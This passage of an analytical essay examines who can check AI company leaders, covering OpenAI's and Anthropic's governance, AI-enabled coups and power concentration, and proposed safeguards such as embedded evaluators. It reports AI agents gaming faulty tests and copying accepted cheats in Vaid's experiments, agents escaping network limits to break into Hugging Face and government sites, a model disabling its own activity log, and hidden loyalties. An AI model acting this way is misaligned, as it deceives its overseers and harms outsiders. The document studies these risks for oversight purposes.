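Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone acting for him, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The company doesn't need the committee's approval, so the release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. A committee that doesn't know about a problem won't step in, and the people most likely to know about one work for Altman.

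Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If the business made a reckless decision, the foundation's directors would also have to judge a decision that many of them had helped to make, and the remedy would be to remove themselves.

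Two people are partly outside this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear what the business's directors discuss and then cast one vote, at the foundation, on whether they stay. An ally with that access might have been useful to the four directors of 2023.

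Aprill thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. The agreement also involves a public official, and neither the monks of Ampleforth nor the islanders of Pitcairn had one nearby. But an agreement with officials can change if the officials consent. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI to ask for new terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, and said that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

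### The trust that chooses most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the crisis there, and set up a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust can generally use that share to elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of the seven.

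*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", which its trustees run to pursue a stated aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. The trustees don't get richer when Anthropic's share price rises, which is an advantage over OpenAI's staff in 2023, who had a financial stake in their company.

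The trustees serve one-year terms, but they elect one another, and the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Nobody outside the trust takes part in the yearly election, so the short terms do little to make trustees answer to the public. Waller expected the rulers of a space settlement to choose their successors in a similar way.

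In October 2026 the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a Harvard astrophysicist. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If so, the trustees could probably spot a conflict of interest more easily than a flaw in a safety test.

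The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee. But the kibbutz managers Shapira described learned to please the people who handed out their next jobs, and trustees who see Anthropic hire a colleague might likewise learn to please the company.

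The trust has also been slow to use its main power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trust still hadn't replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties. So for about five months, without anyone needing to weaken the trust, he could win any vote that split the board evenly, even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the directors.

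### The founders' single share

The seven co-founders get their 50.1% of the general vote from another special share, Class F, which also counts in elections for the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce that percentage, no matter how many the company issues. Anthropic has told public investors that they generally can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

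The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder held about 240 million ordinary shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the seven together owned about a tenth of Anthropic. All of them have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. The pledge weakens their financial motive, which is good, but it also means they would lose less if they ran the company badly.

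*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven can control the share, because a majority decides how to cast its votes. Benjamin Mann, whom many people call a co-founder, isn't one of the seven. If the founders can't agree, perhaps because one has left and the other six have split evenly, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, who would then decide the matter. This gives the founders a good reason to settle their arguments in private.

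The coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts that a group of seven equals would be unstable. Any four members could expel the other three, and those four would then be safe from one another, because expelling one of them would leave an unstable group of three in which each member would risk being expelled next.

Anthropic's rules make the first purge hard. A founder leaves the voting group after quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters article. Four of the seven founders couldn't expel the rest for disagreeing unless they also got to decide what counts as cause. A court could also step in, unlike in the model. The founders have stayed together for more than five years, and some met more than a decade ago, so friendship probably protects them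 better than any rule, though it may also make them slow to vote against each other.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days. Reuters reported that the count includes their successors, so founder control might continue after the founders' own careers end. Once the share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only one group will be up for election each year, so replacing a majority would take at least two annual elections. That would slow a hostile buyer, which seems to be the aim, but also shareholders with a good reason to replace the board.

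### What employees can decide

Anthropic has also given a special class of voting shares, Class E, to employees other than the co-founders. The shares give their holders no money, and their votes count only on what the prospectus calls "certain limited matters". Before the prospectus came out, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which makes the employees' vote important. If the trust appointed a director whom the founders could not accept, the founders would need the employees' support to overrule it.

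At OpenAI, the staff overruled the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's rules give employees part of that power in a form they can use without wrecking the company. This is better for employees, and it means the founders can't defeat the trust alone. But employees work for the founders and own valuable stock, so they may well side with the founders in a dispute about slowing down for safety.

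### What critics and defenders say about Anthropic

Critics doubted the trust long before the public offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it under terms Anthropic had not published. According to Fortune, a Harvard paper prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's but notes that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. Loops, a pseudonymous writer, found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust's agreement.

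That agreement was still secret on 22 October 2026, four weeks before the public could buy shares, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article. The freemen of Massachusetts at least knew whom to ask for their charter, but outsiders who wanted to know how secure Anthropic's trust was could ask only the company and the trustees, the people they hoped to check.

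A broader attack came the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) calls the effort reckless and an attempt to "consolidate power". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement, including Nobel laureates. Their complaint is mostly about what the company does with its power, and a better trust wouldn't answer it because a well-governed company can still join a dangerous race.

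Anthropic defends this design by arguing that somebody has to be able to resist investors, and that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of the mission. The argument has some force, because the shareholders who paid more than $81 billion in the company's public offering could otherwise vote out any leader who delayed a profitable product. Frazier called the design one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but he also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

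The founders and trustees limit each other's power, because the founders can't choose most of the directors and the trustees can't win a general shareholder vote. But both groups came from the same small circle, and neither has to answer to anyone outside the company whom its AI systems might harm.

### A release that somebody wants to stop

To see how these powers might work in practice, suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Tuesday. The Friday before, a tester finds that the model switched off its own activity log in three of 200 long trials. The head of testing wants a month to find out why. The chief executive believes a patch has fixed the problem, and a rival is about to launch a similar model.

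At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would assess the finding and make a recommendation, and Altman or his stand-in would decide. The foundation's safety committee could stop a release if someone told it before Tuesday. The foundation could also replace the directors of the business, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. That would take longer than a weekend and might lead to a repeat of 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

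At Anthropic, the chain of command is less clear. Frazier has not seen any explicit rule that sends such a decision to the board, so it would probably stay with Dario Amodei and the other executives unless the directors stepped in. Because the board supervises management, four directors could order Amodei to wait. Two of the directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were chosen by the trust and form the board's safety and risk committee, so they would be obvious people to tell.

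The trust couldn't order a delay. According to Popular AI's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), it has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could urge their four directors to act, or replace those who refused. They get advance notice of some actions, but the examples loops gives are handing a powerful model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. An ordinary product release may not qualify, so the trustees could learn of it when everyone else does.

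The founders' 50.1% wouldn't give them control over a model's release, because shareholders don't vote on product releases. They would have influence because several of them run the company. Employees could complain or threaten to leave, and public shareholders could sell their shares. People whom a faulty model might harm would have no say, and regulators or courts would probably hear of the problem only after the release.

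So a release at either company could depend on whether the tester tells a director over the weekend. The power to halt releases is of little use if employees are afraid to go around the chief executive. They have more reason to be afraid since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October after a dispute over what they could tell outsiders.

### Founder control at Meta, SpaceX and Google

Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. In 2025 he held about 61% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. For years some shareholders used Meta's annual meetings to press for action on children's safety, and the company resisted. In August 2026, under legal pressure, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to Ya Libnan's repost, but many of the children had grown up by then.

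Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI in early 2026. Before the merger, he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. The merger and SpaceX's later share offering will have changed those figures, but Reuters reported that the offering concentrated power in his hands. Anthropic's arrangement is plainly better on this point because Dario Amodei, unlike Musk, has equals who can outvote him.

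Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has no founder with such control. Google bought it in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would make it more independent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, therefore answers to the managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, who can overrule and remove him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025. Like Providence Island's investors, Alphabet's managers and directors don't represent the people their decisions affect.

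In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had multiple classes of stock with different voting rights, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Defenders of these shares can point to good results. According to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, technology companies with such shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class of stock trailed by 2.4 points.

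This seems to contradict Wasserman's finding that founder control went with lower valuations. But Wasserman studied mostly small private startups, while Ritter's companies had all done well enough to go public. Investors also accept shares with weak voting rights most readily from companies they badly want to own, so founders may keep control because their companies are already promising. In any case, share prices don't measure whether a company withheld a dangerous system.

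### Which powers anyone has used

The table lists the main formal powers and what the public knows about their use.

| Power | Who holds it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss OpenAI's chief executive | The board of the business, which the foundation appoints | Once, in 2023, by the old nonprofit board, and reversed in four days |
| Halt a release at OpenAI | The foundation's safety committee | None made public |
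| Choose four Anthropic directors | The trust | Several appointments, with one seat empty for about five months |
| Remove one of those directors | The trust | None made public |
| Cast 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes | Seven co-founders | Too new to judge |
| Outvote Meta's other shareholders | Zuckerberg | Repeatedly, at annual meetings |

The power used most often at these companies belongs to a founder. The only power used against a founder, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, failed. This evidence is limited, and much of it comes from a single week at OpenAI. It fits Michels' account of leaders whom nobody can replace, but the board may simply have handled the dismissal badly.

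A committee's power to stop a release may have an effect even if it is never used. The village teams in Java stole less once they knew that auditors were coming, and a chief executive may likewise hold back a risky model because a committee could stop it. Or the committee may have gone along with every release because its members had heard only the company's side. Outsiders can't tell which has happened. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much about it. Outsiders would learn more from one published case in which OpenAI's committee had delayed a model, with its reasons, than from the agreement that gives the committee that power.

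AI companies have sometimes held back voluntarily. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it has chosen not to build image and video generators. Both choices cost it sales, at least for a while. But the company's leaders made these choices and could reverse them. As far as the public knows, neither came from the trust overruling anyone.

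## How AI changes what a small group can do without followers

OpenAI's staff were able to bring Sam Altman back in 2023 because the company could hardly have carried on without them. Leaders in the older cases also depended on other people. A merchant captain needed more than a dozen men to work the ship, the managers of Biosphere 2 needed Jane Poynter to stay inside it, and Joshua Hill's rule on Pitcairn ended when the islanders took away his sword. Even people who nearly always obeyed could refuse, desert or talk, and a sensible leader kept that in mind. If AI systems can do the followers' work, leaders may no longer need to consider how followers might react.

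### Three ways to do without followers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. It points out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers. Established democracies rarely face coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to win over many people, and any of them can raise the alarm. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that officials can also carry out a bad order slowly.

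Leaders could do without followers most openly by using an AI workforce that obeys them alone, and they might acquire one without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers overrule them, arguing that this would make it less productive. By replacing the engineers, the company has lost the people who might have refused an order that was legal but wrong. In another scenario, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when they conflict.

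It is hard to say how such systems should behave, because leaders have legitimate authority and a robot that refused whenever it had a doubt would be useless. Human soldiers face the same difficulty, but each decides separately, whereas whoever trains the AI decides for every copy at once.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, serving one person while appearing to serve an institution. Davidson and his colleagues thought this would be very difficult to arrange secretly in a prominent system in 2025, since it would take a lot of technical work and somebody would probably notice. If AI did that work, fewer people would have a chance to notice. Detection will improve, but inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its systems.

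Leaders might not need loyal AI throughout the government if they alone could use the most capable systems. As models become more dangerous, a company may restrict what its staff can do with them while its chief executive demands full access. The restriction would be hard to oppose because there would be genuine safety reasons for it. Cockell feared the same problem with safety rules in space settlements. In the coalition model, sole control of the best AI could give one member enough power to expel all the others.

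Forethought adds that successful plotters could later replace even their closest allies with AI. Allies who foresee this have a good reason to refuse to join, though those who do join may each expect to be the one who is kept.

The whole argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, far beyond the AI of April 2025. Some of the scenarios also assume robots that can replace soldiers. Until machines can do physical work, a leader needs people to guard buildings and repair power lines. But a plotter may not need to automate everything, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup while the rest of the army stayed out.

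Ordinary people could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens, even if it still held elections.

### How much the estimates rest on judgement

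In a forecast published in Forethought's newsletter, nonplus estimates a 23% risk that a tiny group ends up controlling the future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of that, while most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and in the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company.

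Company leaders acting alone contribute less because they would have to overcome their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government already commands those means. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. The dispute at least showed that AI companies and the government don't always want the same thing.

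The government stops being an obstacle if it can't see what the company has, or is no longer stronger than the company. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how that might happen. The leading companies are only a few months apart. If AI made AI research enormously faster, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability, and the police and army might have to depend on the leading company's AI even for protection against that same AI. The company might instead keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. A reader, Linch, replied that governments would more likely take over the companies first, which would move the danger to the executive branch.

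Nobody can settle this from past cases, because there are none. The forecast by nonplus combines direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, and the ranges around its figures are wide. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a route to power has four steps and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance if the previous ones succeed, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. Raising each guess to 60% roughly doubles that to 13%, and no available evidence could show which guess is better.

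Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Someone who sees only a 50% chance that it arrives this century and obeys its controllers would put the overall risk from these routes at about 12%, including 4% from company leaders alone. Those lower figures leave out coups by people who wrongly believe they control their AI. The timing is also a matter of opinion. In ECPS's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson gives about a 50% chance that AI will start improving itself very rapidly within five years.

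The ranking of governments above companies seems somewhat more reliable than the percentages, because governments already have armies, which are a large advantage. But Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that specialists disagree about whether to worry more about the head of an AI lab or a head of state.

### Whether AI systems would refuse or report

AI systems might refuse harmful orders, as human followers could. Developers can train them to do this and to follow the law, and Forethought expects public pressure on developers to do so. An AI system has no wages to lose and no family to threaten, so it lacks some of the reasons people have for keeping quiet, but its owner can retrain it.

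In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how well AI agents stick to a rule when others around them break it. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and reward hacking means cheating to pass a check. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. Under the instructions, the agent could not use tricks to pass the test and had to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. It could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually marked code in this record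 as accepted if it passed all the visible tests.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions mentioned that passing code would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents who then saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents may have both treated acceptance as permission and learned how to cheat from the rejected code.

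Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let agents see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was at 12% by the end when they posted warnings. No agent in the networks cheated on the next problem, so the habit didn't always last. In one conversation, though, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were about twice as likely to cheat on a new problem as those who had seen an empty record.

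Warnings worked best before the check had accepted a cheat. When the record had no labels, one planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The most hopeful result came from Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Developers can evidently build a system that follows a rule when its teammates don't. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a good record in one setting may not hold in another.

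These experiments differ considerably from a coup. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, all the tasks were programming problems, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model. No leader ordered anyone to cheat. A model that games a faulty test might still refuse to help overthrow a government. But every agent had a written rule against cheating, and a mark of acceptance from the system was enough to make most of them break it. This is worrying because leaders who run an AI workforce would also decide what the system accepts.

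Many copies of an AI system may also protect less than many followers would. Suppose each of 80 sailors has a 5% chance of reporting a crime. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. If 80 copies of an AI system all respond the same way, the chance stays at 5%. Real copies would fall in between, since Vaid's agents often ran on the same model but behaved differently depending on what they had seen.

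A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Vaid describes an earlier study in which agents told their group about a cheat but had no way to stop the cheat from spreading. An AI system that could report a chief executive's order only to the chief executive would be in the same position as a Rajneeshpuram resident complaining to Sheela.

### Speed and harm to outsiders

Fast AI makes it harder for people to oversee those who control it. Forethought suggests that an advanced system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At a month per day, an AI workforce would do more than seven years' thinking between quarterly board meetings, and more than a year's during a two-week no-confidence vote like Python's. In an interview published by Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will still work. Inspectors could use fast AI to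 keep up, but only if their systems were nearly as good as the ones they were inspecting.

The harm from a badly run AI company would also fall mostly on outsiders. In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that some months earlier its agents had got into sites belonging to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not noticed at the time. Evidence about how members restrain their own leaders, such as the record of Engelberg's elected abbots, is therefore less useful for AI than evidence about outside checks. But wider harm also gives powerful outsiders a reason to step in. A government is more likely to act on a break-in to its own systems than on rumours about a remote commune.

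### Chips, courts and rival employers

Leaders who could do without followers would still need chips, electricity and money. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, so even the richest must buy most of what it needs from others. Investors and suppliers can therefore refuse to help, as merchant shipowners could refuse to fit out a voyage, but they may use that power only to protect their profits, as the investors in Providence Island did. High costs restrain leaders now, but they also leave fewer companies able to compete and may eventually leave a leader without rivals.

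Courts can reach AI companies much faster than they reached Pitcairn. But Görgen points out that the September accord at the White House gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish a breach. Other laws still bind the companies, and a judge can order them to stop. The law helps least in the two routes that nonplus considers most likely, because the head of government in those routes is either the company's partner or an autocrat.

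Staff who are free to join a rival can restrain a company only while the company needs them and a rival would hire them. Automation threatens both conditions. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* also warns that a company with fewer people doing research will have fewer whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny. Small groups may be easier to coerce or corrupt, and more likely to make rash decisions. Staff can probably win lasting limits on their leaders' power more easily before AI can do the staff's work.

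### Which mechanisms carry over

The table assumes that AI can do most of the work leaders now need people for.

| Mechanism | Earlier example | With a capable AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Followers refuse to work | OpenAI's staff in 2023 | Fails, unless the AI itself refuses |
| Followers remove a leader by force | Pirate crews, Pitcairn under Hill | Weakens, and fails if AI also controls the weapons |
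| Members leave for another group | AI researchers joining rivals | Weakens as companies need fewer people |
| Somebody tells outsiders | The 1996 allegation on Pitcairn | Weakens, because fewer people know |
| Partners at the top restrain one another | Anthropic's seven co-founders | Weakens if one of them controls the best AI |
| People work harder for a leader they elected | Ugandan farmers | Fails, because obedient AI needs no persuading |
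| Leaders know more than those who could remove them | Michels' party officials | Carries over, and may grow stronger |
| One person controls what reaches the leader | Sheela at Rajneeshpuram | Carries over |
| Leaders behave better when they expect inspection | Road audits in Java | Carries over if inspectors have access and good enough AI |
| Funders withhold money or supplies | Merchant shipowners | Carries over while AI needs costly chips |
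| A court removes a leader | Synanon, Biosphere 2 | Carries over for companies, but weakens if the head of government is involved |

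## Safeguards proposed and tried for small AI teams

AI may weaken strikes and resignations as checks on a leader, but inspection and courts should keep more of their force. Many of the safeguards people now propose for AI companies rely on outsiders, or on insiders with a protected right to object. The companies began trying a few of them in autumn 2026.

### Inspectors inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, study its internal tests and publish what they find. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between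 May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The historical evidence for inspectors comes from the Benedictine visitors, who questioned monks in person, and the Javanese road teams, who stole less when they expected an audit.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff have company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in a few categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

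METR had already been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. For this study, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

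The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, declined on 4 December to give the committee the full report because the redacted information could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Readers therefore have to trust METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of those employees.

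METR's conduct partly answers this objection. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study, only free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) said that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that it expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the danger from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So the social ties haven't kept METR quiet, but Anthropic can still ignore its findings or end the arrangement.

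OpenAI's inspectors have less freedom. Altman promised employee-like access in September, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also stop Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

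These limits on conversation may do more harm than the redactions. In Java, anonymous comment forms did little when neighbourhood heads chose who received them, and a list of approved employees could filter complaints in the same way. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might keep Apollo from reaching its main findings, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

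Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks at OpenAI to examine the company's tests for deception and cheating. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may be the most capable ones, so the public would learn least about the models that matter most. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee would have at least one source of information that doesn't depend on what Altman's staff choose to tell it.

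### Protected dissent

Inspectors who come for six weeks need employees to tell them where to look. Employees are more likely to speak up if they know whom they may tell and can't be fired for it. The 1996 allegation on Pitcairn led to an investigation only because it reached people outside the island.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows that a disagreement between a company and its staff about the rules can end in firings. According to ABC News, OpenAI said an investigation had found that Korbak, Wang and Balesni broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. NPR confirms that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating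 the Hugging Face attack. The three researchers later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said at the time. Even if OpenAI was right, its staff now have reason to check with a manager before they answer an evaluator's question, which defeats much of the purpose of having evaluators.

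California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The staff may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. But private evaluators such as METR aren't among the protected recipients, so the act might not protect a researcher who tells METR first.

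The main objection to wider protection is that it would encourage leaks. A researcher may misunderstand a test, or may hand a rival something valuable along with the warning. Companies could reduce this risk by protecting only reports made to a short list of people. They could add embedded evaluators to that list by contract, since companies already trust these evaluators with confidential material.

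### A name on each decision and a power to stop it

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI company answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They would accept an answer only if it named a person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop that the company had used or tested under independent observation, though a company that had never stopped anything could say so.

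The first of three recommended measures is to record each important decision in writing before anyone acts on it. Suppose a model switched off its own activity log in three of 200 trials and is due for release on Tuesday. Before the release, the company would write down who supplied the test results, who objected and why, who decided, and whether it could still reverse the decision. It would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that named the chief executive who overrode the warning but not the tester who gave it.

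The second measure, the supervisor, would be a team inside the company, paid from a fund that all the companies pay into, so that no company could cut off a critic's pay. The team could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. It would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

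The third measure is to publish two figures for each new model, the time the company took to build it and the time an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company builds one model in six months and outsiders check it in two. The next model takes three months to build and four to check. If the company starts a third model at once and again needs three months, it will finish a month before the check of the second is complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished checking "review debt". They don't treat any particular ratio of the two times as dangerous, because a quick review can be better than a slow one. Each company would instead say in advance what must be complete before it takes the next step.

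No AI company has adopted the whole scheme. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no company that had said who outside it could stop any of its work. The OpenAI Foundation's committee comes closest, despite the overlap between the two boards. Bank supervisors have had the power to give orders for about a century, but a power to stop can fail if its holder hesitates. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. A company could test its own arrangement by letting the supervisor halt a minor release for a day and seeing whether the engineers obey.

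Naming one person could make them a scapegoat or encourage timid decisions. Surgeons whose death rates are public can protect their records by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the person by how they decided. Someone who disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing would have a good defence even if the release went wrong. Charles Vane's crew could judge his retreat fairly because they all knew who had made the decision.

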